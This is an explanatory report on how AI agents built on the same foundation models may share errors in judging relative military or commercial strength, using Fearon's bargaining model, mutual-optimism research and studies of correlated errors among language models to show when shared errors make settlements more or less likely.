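# Correlated estimation errors among AI agents built on shared foundation models

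## What do AI agents share, and how can misjudged strength lead to a fight?

An estimation error is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Two estimators have correlated errors when their errors tend to rise and fall together, so that where one guesses too high, the other usually does too. AI agents may have correlated errors because many of them run on the same few underlying models, and a flaw in a model can appear in every product that uses it.

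The errors discussed here are misjudgements of relative strength, the probability that a given side would win a fight. Since the 1970s, historians and political scientists have argued that rivals who disagree about that probability are more likely to go to war than rivals who agree. Governments and companies may come to rely on AI agents for these estimates, or let agents act on them, and two opponents may then be relying on closely related models. Whether that makes a fight more or less likely depends partly on how developers build the agents and partly on how bargaining fails.

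### From base model to agent

A foundation model, or base model, is a large model that developers train on broad data and then use to build many products and agents. For a language model, the first stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The model picks up most of its general information about armies, weapons, companies and past wars at this stage, along with any slant in the text.

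In post-training, which comes next, the developer adjusts the parameters again so that the model follows instructions and does particular kinds of work well. These adjustments are based on sample answers that people write or rate, or on an automatic checker's scores for the model's attempts at a task. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability come increasingly from this stage. So two models with much the same pretraining can still behave differently.

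Developers can also make new models from a finished one. In fine-tuning, a company trains an existing model a little further on its own material, such as a bank's loan files or a ministry's reports. In distillation, a developer trains a new and usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Distillation is the less obvious way for errors to spread, because the new model may come from a different company and have none of the old model's parameters, yet still pick up its errors along with its skills.

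An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with its own instructions, tools and information. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of deployed agents, lists the base model as one of several components, along with how the system reasons and the tools it can use. Ordinary software, often called scaffolding, connects these parts by passing the model its instructions, sending its requests to a browser or database and returning the results.

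*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers, who run their own models. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose among models from several providers. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents from templates, supports only OpenAI's models. Two competing firms that both used Breeze would have the same supplier's models and the same scaffolding, but different instructions and company records.

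Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates potential single points of failure, citing price changes, service outages and safety regressions. A misjudgement shared by every agent in a model family would be a similar failure, but harder to notice. Their count is limited evidence about rivals in a serious conflict, because it draws on public documentation of general-purpose products that anyone can obtain and leaves out whatever a defence ministry or an AI company runs in-house. Two agents "on GPT" may also run on different versions, since a family can include several models.

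Shared-base agents are agents built from the same foundation model, whatever their later training or instructions. Two such agents on opposite sides of a dispute always share their pretraining. If both sides rent the same finished model, the agents also share its post-training, but if each side has fine-tuned its own copy, the copies may have diverged. Rivals that buy from different developers can still have agents with much in common, because developers train on much the same public text and sometimes distil from one another's models. Rivals normally don't share private information, such as the state of their forces, their plans and their allies' promises, and each agent is instructed to look after its own side.

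### Why fighting is a puzzle

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". According to its publisher, Simon & Schuster, the book studies more than 200 years of conflict and finds that opposing leaders usually had incompatible expectations. Often each expected to defeat the other; in other wars one side expected to win and its rival at least expected not to lose. This evidence is limited because a record of wars leaves out equally hopeful rivals who settled.

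It also leaves out a step. Fighting destroys things, and both sides know this beforehand, so even rivals who are optimistic about winning have a reason to look for a deal that avoids the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this into a small model that most later work starts from. He wrote about states, but he also noted an exact parallel in the economics of lawsuits, where two parties can settle or go to trial. The model needs only two sides, something to divide, and a way of fighting over it that causes losses.

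Suppose sides A and B dispute a good worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A fight is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A on average, so A does better with any settlement that gives it more than 50. A fight is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B does better with any settlement that gives it more than 30 and A less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. This is the settlement range (Fearon calls it the bargaining range), and its width, 20, is the sum of the two costs.

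If *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs as shares of the good, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its position depends on the sides' strength and its width on their costs. Even a side that is certain to lose has some bargaining power. If A were sure to win, the range would run from 90 to 100, and B might keep as much as 10, because A would have only 90 left after the costs of fighting.

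Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side prefers a gamble over the whole good to a certain share of the same average value, and that the sides can divide the good finely or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. He regards all three assumptions as mild. He measures each side's costs of fighting relative to how much it values the good, so a side that cares little about the good has, in effect, high costs even if it would suffer little damage.

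### When the two estimates part

So far both sides have known that A's chance of winning is 0.6. Suppose instead that each relies on its own estimate, with A putting its chance at 0.75 and B putting A's chance at 0.45. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a fight, so it will accept no less than 65. B expects 55 − 10 = 45, so it will concede at most 55 to A, and no division satisfies both. The true chance has not changed, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 would still leave both better off than fighting, but neither side can identify that range from its own estimate.

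The estimate gap is A's estimate of A's chance minus B's estimate of A's chance, here 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The table shows what happens as the gap grows while the costs stay at 10 each.

| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Estimate gap | Least A accepts | Most B concedes to A | Divisions both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 55 | 65 | 55 to 65 |
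| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 60 | 60 | 60 only |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 65 | 55 | none |

The rule behind the table follows from the shares each side will accept. A accepts any share of at least *p*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B accepts any share for A of at most *p*<sub>B</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are their estimates of the probability that A wins, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are their costs as shares of the good. A settlement that both accept on their own estimates therefore exists only if *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, meaning that the estimate gap is at most the sum of the two costs.

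Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. In the last row of the table, A gives itself 75% and B gives itself 55%, which makes 130%, and the excess over 100% is the estimate gap. As Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War*, one side can even think it is more likely to lose than to win. If A gives itself 80% and B gives itself 40%, the sum is still 120%. The second and third rows are also cases of mutual optimism, but there the costs of fighting are large enough that an acceptable division still exists. Some authors use the term only for the severe case in which no acceptable division remains, which has caused some misunderstandings.

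*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, breaks down the gap between the two sides' estimates in a way that suits disputes over new technology. Suppose A has an untested weapon and wins with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. A is 75% confident that it works, and B is 25% confident. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.75 by A's estimate and 0.45 by B's, the same estimates that left no range for a settlement above. The gap of 0.30 is the difference in confidence (0.5) multiplied by the difference the weapon makes (0.6), so a disagreement about a fact is more dangerous the more that fact affects the outcome. If the weapon only raised A's chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the same disagreement would produce a gap of 0.10, and the two sides could settle.

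Fearon corrects Blainey by pointing out that two sides can agree completely about their relative strength and still fight. For instance, A may not know how much B minds the losses a war would bring, and so may demand more than B will accept. Fearon also gives a large place to commitment problems, in which a deal exists but one side would have reason to break it, as it might if striking first gave it an advantage.

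### Where the disagreement comes from

Fearon lists three ways opponents can reach conflicting estimates. Emotion or ideology may bias them, as when leaders come to believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. The question may be hard enough that competent analysts with the same facts disagree about how a new tactic or weapon will perform. Or each side may have private information. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs about an uncertain event.

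The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 shows how private information can lead to a fight. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to well over 100%. Fearon traces much of the difference to things only the Japanese knew, including the results of their far better intelligence and the effect of a decade of army reforms. Japan might have gained by sharing some of this, since Russia refused to make real concessions to an opponent it considered weak, but the information was useful in battle only while it stayed secret.

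Slantchev describes the same problem in Korea in 1950. China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them at night. Slantchev argues that American commanders would probably have stayed out of the North if they had known. But showing the troops would also have exposed them to American air power, so China hid them, and the two sides fought. Simply telling an opponent how strong you are does not solve the problem either, because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, and its opponent knows this.

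When two opponents consult the same model, they remove some of these sources of disagreement but not others. Bias and differences in how analysts work through a hard problem lie largely in the reasoning, and an agent's reasoning comes mostly from its model. Private information comes from the files and tools that each side gives its own agent, so it can still lead the two sides to disagree.

### Can rational sides fight out of optimism?

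There is a serious argument that fully rational opponents would never fight for this reason. Fey and Ramsay illustrate it with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then agree to bet on who has the higher number, and each pays a small fee if the bet goes ahead. Judging by their own roll alone, each should accept with a 4 or more. But if Bob accepts only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. Two sixes would tie and lose the fee, so nobody should bet. Similarly, a rational side treats an opponent's willingness to fight as evidence of the opponent's strength.

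Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational sides, provided that they start from the same prior beliefs, that war happens only if both stand firm, and that either can choose a settlement instead. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that the last condition lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They defend the standard model, in which one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. The first side may be confident enough that its opponent is weak to risk a low offer, and war follows if the opponent is in fact strong. They argue that war occurs in this model if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that only one side in that model has private information, so the optimism is not truly mutual, and that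 giving the other side a little private information is enough to overturn the result. They also show that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for one. The objection about imposed peace seems right for real crises, since few attackers need their victim's consent. Their reply is still a useful warning that a gap in estimates raises the danger of a fight but does not determine whether one happens.

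AI agents can't be assumed to reason perfectly, so the 2007 paper's results on imperfect reasoning apply to them more directly. Fey and Ramsay's no-war theorem still holds under some failures of reasoning, such as ignoring bad news, but not under all of them. They also prove that, for finite games, a model in which the sides start from the same prior beliefs but process information badly is strategically equivalent to one in which they reason perfectly from different priors. So it may not matter for the bargaining whether an agent overrates its side because its prior beliefs were slanted or because it misreads incoming reports.

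AI agents built on the same foundation model have a more similar starting point than any two military general staffs have had, though each agent has its own instructions and files. An error in the model may favour the same side in both agents' estimates, or it may lead each agent to overrate the side it serves. How does using one model for both estimates affect the gap between them?

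## When do shared errors bring rivals' estimates together, and when do they push them apart?

If a shared model overrates side A, perhaps because its training text overstates the value of A's tanks, both agents overrate A and their estimates stay close together. If the model leads each agent to overrate its own side, their estimates move apart.

A small model makes this exact by adding errors to Fearon's condition, under which a settlement exists as long as the gap between the two sides' estimates is no larger than their combined costs of fighting. The model is an illustration made for this report, not an established theory, and its numbers are hypothetical.

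### Three parts of an error

Let *p* be A's true chance of winning, meaning the chance a competent analyst would give after reading both sides' files. Each agent's estimate of *p* can be wrong for three reasons.

The common part, *m*, comes from the shared model and is the same for both agents. The private part, *u*<sub>A</sub> for A's agent and *u*<sub>B</sub> for B's, comes from whatever only one agent has in front of it. It covers secret files that the other agent lacks, and also accidents, such as a search that missed an important report. The self-favouring part, *f*<sub>A</sub> or *f*<sub>B</sub>, is the amount by which an agent overrates the side it works for. The two estimates of A's chance are then:

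*p*<sub>A</sub> = *p* + *m* + *u*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>A</sub>

*p*<sub>B</sub> = *p* + *m* + *u*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>

The last term in the second line has a minus sign because an agent that overrates B underrates A. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the estimate gap:

*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> = (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>) + (*f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub>)

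When we subtract one rival's estimate from the other's, the error they share cancels, however large it is. The difference between their private errors remains, and it sometimes widens the gap between the estimates and sometimes narrows it. The errors each rival makes in its own favour add together.

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.60 and the shared model overrates it by 0.10. A's private information raises its agent's estimate of that chance by 0.02, B's lowers its agent's estimate by 0.03, and each agent overrates its own side by 0.05. A's agent then estimates 0.77 and B's agent estimates 0.62. Both estimates are too high, but they differ by only 0.15, so with combined costs of 0.20 the two sides can settle. If B instead used a model that underrated A's chance by 0.05, with everything else unchanged, its agent would estimate 0.47. The gap would then be 0.30, and no division would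 satisfy both sides.

The correlation that matters here is between agents' errors, meaning the differences between their estimates and the true value, rather than between the estimates themselves. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) describes a lawsuit over a car crash in which each party has its own evidence of how fast the car was going. Their estimates will usually be close because both reflect the same true speed, but their errors are independent. For the errors to be correlated, both parties would have to rely on the same faulty instrument, such as a speed camera that reads five miles an hour too high. Two good agents built on unrelated models would also usually produce similar estimates, because both would be close to the truth.

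### How correlation narrows the gap

Let *s* be the standard deviation of each agent's error across many disputes. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within *s* of the average. Let *r* be the correlation between the agents' errors. We leave out self-favouring errors for now.

The variance of a quantity is the square of its spread. The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far they move together. Each agent's error has variance *s*², and the covariance is *r* × *s*², so:

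variance of the estimate gap = *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*² = 2*s*²(1 − *r*)

When the two agents' errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), the gap between their estimates is always zero. When the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the gap has a larger spread than either agent's own error, because one agent may overestimate while the other underestimates.

If the two private parts are unrelated to each other and to the common part, *r* is the share of each agent's error variance that comes from the common part. With *s* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.8, the common part has a spread of about 0.13 and the private part about 0.07. Replacing one of the two models with an unrelated model of equal quality would reduce *r* to 0 without changing either agent's accuracy. A higher *r* at the same *s* therefore makes the agents agree more often without making either one better at judging strength.

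Economists who study lawsuits have used a close relative of this model since 1984, when Priest and Klein asked which disputes go to trial. Lee and Klerman (2016) formalized it rigorously in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*. The plaintiff and the defendant each see the merits of the case with a normally distributed error. They go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than the net cost of a trial, as a share of the damages. This is Fearon's condition applied to lawsuits. Priest and Klein treated the two errors as independent, but Lee and Klerman note that their proof about which cases reach trial also covers errors that are not.

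### When correlation helps and when it hurts

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with *s* = 0.15, and combined costs are 0.20, or 10 for each side when the good is worth 100. Self-favouring errors of a fixed size move the average gap from zero to *f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub> without changing its spread. The chance that no division satisfies both sides is then the chance that the gap, which is normal with that average and the variance above, exceeds 0.20.

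| Error correlation *r* | No self-favouring error | 0.05 each | 0.10 each | 0.15 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| 0.95 | under 1% | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Without self-favouring errors, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 nearly eliminates the risk that the two estimates are too far apart for a deal. With a self-favouring error of 0.05 on each side, the same increase halves the risk. With 0.15 on each side, it raises the risk, because the average gap of 0.30 already exceeds the costs. Uncorrelated errors sometimes bring such estimates close enough for a deal by chance, and correlation makes this less likely.

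So correlation pulls the gap towards its average. That helps when the average gap, *f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>B</sub>, is below the combined costs of fighting, and hurts when it is above them. When the two are equal, correlation makes no difference, which is why the fourth column doesn't change.

In the table, two agents on unrelated models with no self-favouring error fail to find a deal 17% of the time, while two agents with an error correlation of 0.8 and a self-favouring error of 0.05 each fail 15% of the time. Raising that self-favouring error to about 0.055 on each side would cancel the benefit of the shared model. If a popular model has a larger self-favouring error than the alternatives, it could be the worse choice for both sides even though its errors are highly correlated.

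The result also depends heavily on how much each side would lose by fighting. In a war that would cause each side to lose 40 out of 100, correlation would raise the chance of deadlock only if the self-favouring errors averaged more than 0.40, which is very large. Losses are much smaller in a price war or a minor cyberattack. If each side loses only 2, for a combined loss of 0.04, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the chance of deadlock only from 43% to 34%, even without any self-favouring error. With a self-favouring error of 0.03 on each side, the same correlation raises the chance from 54% to 58%. Sharing a model therefore gives the least protection where losses from fighting are smallest, which is probably also where governments and companies will first let agents act on their own estimates.

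### Self-favouring errors that vary

The table treats each agent's self-favouring error as fixed, but a model might overrate its own side a lot when the evidence is about morale and hardly at all when it is about the number of ships. Two agents on that model would then overrate their own sides in the same disputes. Both errors are measured on A's chance, so one goes up when the other goes down, and *r* falls. If this were the only source of error, *r* would be −1 and the gap would have a spread of 2*s*.

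If the pair of agents with *r* = 0.8 also has a self-favouring error that averages zero, has a spread of 0.10 across disputes, and is equal for both agents in each dispute, the correlation between their errors drops to about 0.25. Their chance of deadlock rises from 2% to about 18%, roughly the same as for two unrelated models without this error. Measuring the correlation on neutral questions, where neither agent represents a side, would not capture this effect and could make rivals' agents look much more likely to agree than they are.

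An agent can favour its own side because of a shortcut in reasoning, without anything like loyalty or vanity. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019), an economics paper about war, describes two players who each have either high resources or none, with equal probability, and know only their own. The winner of a war gets everything, minus a cost. A careful player notices that a rich opponent is a bigger prize but also harder to beat. A naive player knows the correct average chance of winning and the correct average prize, but multiplies them as if they were unrelated.

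Consider an example with resources of 100, a cost of 5 to the winner, and a 90% chance that a rich player beats a poor one. A careful rich player values a war at 91.5 and prefers to keep the 100 it already has. A naive rich player values it at 101.5 and prefers to fight. A naive poor player also overvalues the war by 10. The paper proves that naive reasoning always raises the gains both players expect from war, provided that stronger players are more likely to win and beating a stronger opponent yields more.

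Strictly, this is a mistake about what a fight is worth, since the naive player estimates the average chance of winning correctly. But it affects bargaining in the same way as a self-favouring error, because both sides raise the minimum they will accept. If a foundation model tended to reason this way, every agent built on it would be too keen to fight, whichever side it served. If both sides used such agents, this single flaw would add to the estimate gap twice, once through each side.

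### What a shared model leaves in place

Rivals' estimates can still differ because of private information. In the three-part split, the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two private parts if there are no self-favouring errors, so a better or more widely shared model doesn't reduce it. Agents can reduce it only by learning what the other side knows.

Rival agents could in principle bring their estimates together by talking. Lee and Klerman cite Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start from the same prior beliefs, and whose final estimates are common knowledge between them, must have the same estimate. Agents built on the same foundation model start from more similar beliefs than most human rivals do, so if each could see the other's honest estimate, their estimates should end up close.

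Lee and Klerman point out that it is unclear whether any procedure would give both parties a reason to reveal their real estimates. A weak side has a reason to claim strength, and Slantchev describes why a strong side may want to look weak: its opponent may then prepare badly or rush into a fight. This second incentive is harder to overcome, because a side that wants to look weak won't use even a convincing way of proving its strength.

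Using the same model doesn't change either incentive, but it may give each side a new tool. A can test a message on its own copy of the model to see how a similar agent interprets it before sending it to B. B can use its own copy to see what A's agent would likely write if it were bluffing. Neither copy has the other side's files, and it is hard to predict which side gains more.

Rival governments also give their agents different instructions. One may tell its agent to plan for the worst, while the other tells its agent to look for openings. Slantchev mentions a difference of doctrine that would apply here, in which one side has organised its forces around attack and expects its offensive to succeed, while the other has planned around defence and expects that offensive to fail. Two agents on one model might judge the merits of attack and defence alike if asked in the abstract, but they may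 judge them differently once each has its own side's doctrine, and the staff papers defending it, in its instructions. These inputs push the estimates apart by moving each agent towards its own side's view.

### Cases in which the common part does not cancel

The common part of the errors cancelled because the model adds errors directly to a probability. This is a fair approximation in an even contest. If A's true chance is 0.5 and the spread is 0.15, an estimate almost never falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With the same spread and a true chance of 0.9, about a quarter of the estimates would be above 1, which is impossible. Klerman and colleagues make the same point about lawsuits: when the true chance is near 0 or 1, estimates can't have large errors and still be right on average. A side with a 95% chance of winning can overestimate that chance by at most 0.05.

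Priest and Klein avoided this by having the parties estimate the strength of the case, which has no upper or lower limit, and then converting that estimate into a probability. In Lee and Klerman's version, each side's estimate always stays between 0 and 1, and trials are most likely in close cases. With net trial costs at a third of the damages, the value Priest and Klein used in their simulations, Lee and Klerman's formulas give a 22% chance of trial when the merits are exactly at the legal threshold and about 4% when they are two standard deviations of the parties' error away from it. The parties make the same mistakes in a one-sided case, but these hardly affect who they think will win.

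A shared error can change the gap between two agents' estimates even though both agents make it. Suppose each side has private evidence that doubles the odds in its own favour. If both agents start from even odds, A's agent estimates A's chance of winning at 67% and B's agent estimates it at 33%, a gap of 0.33. If both start from odds of nine to one for A, their estimates are about 95% and 82%, a gap of 0.13. With combined costs of 0.20, only the second pair can settle. So if the shared model makes a one-sided contest look even, the agents' common mistake about the starting odds widens the gap between them. A shared error that makes an even contest look one-sided would narrow it.

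Shared errors can also push estimates apart when a weapon is new. In Slantchev's example of an untested weapon, rivals disagree about whether it works, and the more the weapon matters, the more that disagreement separates their estimates. If the model behind both agents has absorbed a lot of excited writing about the weapon and exaggerates its effect, the agents agree on how much the weapon matters, but the exaggeration widens the gap between their estimates.

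Only the sum of the two sides' costs enters the condition for a trial, so costs of 2 and 18 leave a settlement range just as wide as costs of 10 and 10. Unequal stakes do change the condition when the settlement is a sum of money. Lee and Klerman discuss lawsuits in which winning is worth more to one side than losing costs the other. For instance, a patent holder may need to win one case to keep suing other infringers. The condition then multiplies the plaintiff's estimate by the ratio of the stakes, so the part common to both sides' estimates no longer cancels.

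Suppose A is the patent holder, A's stake is 1.5 times B's, and net trial costs are 0.20. If both sides correctly put A's chance of winning at 0.3, A's expected gain exceeds B's expected loss by 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, and they can settle. If a shared model leads both to put it at 0.5, the difference is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and they go to trial even though they agree on the odds. This problem doesn't come up in Fearon's version, because the sides divide the good itself and he measures each side's costs against its own valuation.

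Agents may also differ in skill, so that their errors have different spreads. The variance of the gap is then *s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*rs*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>. If A's agent is very good, with a spread of 0.05, and B's is poor, with 0.25, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 reduces the chance of deadlock only from 22% to 17%. Even perfectly correlated errors would leave a gap, because B's errors would be five times the size of A's.

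Correcting a shared error in only one agent can prevent a settlement. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.60, both agents use a model that overrates A by 0.25, and there are no other errors. Both estimate 0.85 and can settle, though on terms that favor A. If B's developers then correct the error in their own copy, B's agent estimates 0.60 and B will concede at most 70 out of 100. A's agent still estimates 0.85, so A will accept no less than 75, and they can no longer reach a deal. If A's developers had made the correction instead, the settlement range would have widened. A side has the strongest reason to look for shared errors that understate its chances, and correcting such an error on that side alone makes settlement harder.

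### No acceptable settlement is not yet a fight

Each percentage above is the chance that no division satisfies both sides on their own estimates. When this happens, neither side has to attack immediately. They may wait, gather more information, or ask a third party to step in, and any of these can change the estimates before fighting starts.

Rivals can also fight when the gap between their estimates is smaller than their combined costs of fighting. Lee and Klerman describe the litigation version of the condition, that the gap exceeds the costs, as sufficient for a trial but not strictly necessary, because parties who could both gain from a settlement may still bargain too hard and miss it. The standard bargaining model that Slantchev and Tarar defend shows how this can happen. Suppose side S makes a single offer to side D. D's chance of winning is 0.7 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak,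 S thinks there is a 40% chance that D is strong, and fighting costs each side 0.10. S's average estimate of D's chance is then 0.58. If D is in fact strong, the estimate gap is 0.12, less than the combined costs of 0.20, and by their own estimates both sides would prefer any deal that gave D between 0.60 and 0.68 to fighting.

S won't offer 0.60, which would certainly bring peace but leave S with 0.40. An offer of 0.40 leaves S with 0.44 on average, so S makes that offer even though only a weak D would accept it and a strong D would go to war. In this bargaining model, S makes the low offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong D at or below a threshold. The threshold equals the difference between D's two possible chances of winning, divided by that difference plus the combined costs of war, which comes to 50% with these numbers. A shared model could give both agents the same view of what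 a strong D and a weak D can do, but S would still not know which of them it faced.

Rational opponents may also infer something from each other's restraint. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, study two countries that can each start a war or accept an equal split. In one example, each country is equally likely to have a new offensive weapon, a defence against that weapon, or neither. A country with the defence wins 57% of the time on average, so if its costs of war are low enough, it should prefer war to an equal split. Two such countries are mutually optimistic, yet they stay at peace in the only equilibrium. Each reasons that its choice matters only if the other has not attacked, and only a country with the offensive weapon would attack. Against the remaining opponents, its chance of winning is no better than even, so war is not worth the costs.

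In their other example, war can occur even though nobody is optimistic. Two of the three types of country are equally strong and the third is vulnerable. If each country expects the other to attack unless the other is vulnerable, then holding back is a sign of vulnerability, and attacking a country that holds back is advantageous. War follows in eight cases out of nine. The example also has a peaceful equilibrium, in which everyone expects restraint and nobody has a reason to attack. The sides' estimates of relative strength are the same in both equilibria. Two agents on one model might well be more likely than two unrelated agents to expect the same thing of each other, but whether they expect restraint or attack would depend on the model.

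Fighting usually provides information that talking couldn't. Slantchev argues that battles gradually show both sides how strong they really are, until their estimates are close enough to make a settlement possible again, and that this is why most wars end before either side is completely defeated. Fighting reveals private information well, since using hidden troops and untested weapons shows what they can do. A habit of favouring one's own side could last longer. If each agent attributes its own side's defeats to bad luck and its victories to strength, their estimates can be as far apart after a battle as before it.

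## How alike are the errors of different language models, and why?

So far this report has used hypothetical values for the size of the two agents' errors and the correlation between them. Researchers have measured shared errors on exam questions, forecasts and rough numerical estimates, which have correct answers to compare with. Nobody can check an estimate of who would have won a fight that never took place, so these measurements are the nearest available evidence.

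### Picking the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This left out agreement on correct answers. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

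When two models both answered a question wrong on Hugging Face, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks among the wrong options. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

A regression relates how often two models agreed to the characteristics of the pair. On Hugging Face, two average models from different companies and with different architectures (the basic design of the network) agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. So on HELM two strong models from competing companies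 tended to share more errors than two average ones from the same company. The characteristics explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. When two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. This is unsurprising if Meta built the image model on the related text model. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Rival firms that each bought one of them would have had practically the same errors, even if they believed their advice was independent.

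### Allowing for chance

Counting shared wrong answers ignores how sure each model was. A model that puts 51% on a wrong option and 49% on the right one counts the same as a model that puts 99% on the wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that uses the probabilities, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

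The calculation starts with observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>. This is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. If one model gives four options probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the other gives them 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the chance is 0.28 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34.

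The next step is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same quality, *c*<sub>exp</sub>. Goel and colleagues take the average probability that each model gives to the correct option and assume that an unrelated model would spread the remainder evenly over the wrong ones. If both models average 0.8 on four-option questions, *c*<sub>exp</sub> = 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 0.653. Then:

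CAPA = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of their quality would, and 1 is the maximum. The pair above, which agrees 0.75 of the time, has a CAPA of 0.28. Two weaker models that give the correct option an average probability of 0.5 and also agree 0.75 of the time have a CAPA of 0.63, because unrelated models of that quality would agree only a third of the time.

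Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in more accurate groups, both overall and within individual subject categories.

### Faulty keys and tempting options

If a test's answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the correct answer appear to make the same error. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key to a four-option test are wrong, and two models have completely independent errors. With a correct key, they would agree on 33% of the questions that both got wrong, and their CAPA would be 0. The table shows what a researcher would measure with the faulty key.

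| True accuracy of each model | Same answer when the key marks both wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 0.01 |
| 75% | 44% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

A few errors in the answer key could make models look more alike as they improve, even if their real errors stayed unrelated. More accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of the errors counted against them.

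Faulty answer keys can't explain most of the agreement on Hugging Face. Models there often get half the questions wrong. Goel and colleagues report accuracies of 41% and 51% for two widely used models on similar material. At that accuracy, with ten options per question, a 3% error rate in the key raises agreement between independent models by only one or two points, while Kim and colleagues measured agreement about 30 points above the random rate. The key could matter more on HELM, which has fewer options, but the table's 44% for models that are right three quarters of the time is still well below 60%.

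*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) checked whether a faulty answer key explained the models' shared error on 529 questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. It flagged 29 questions (5.5%) on which the models agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. The researchers could independently check the value for only four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Dropping the 29 questions reduced the models' average shared error by about 5%, so the key was not the main source of that error on this test.

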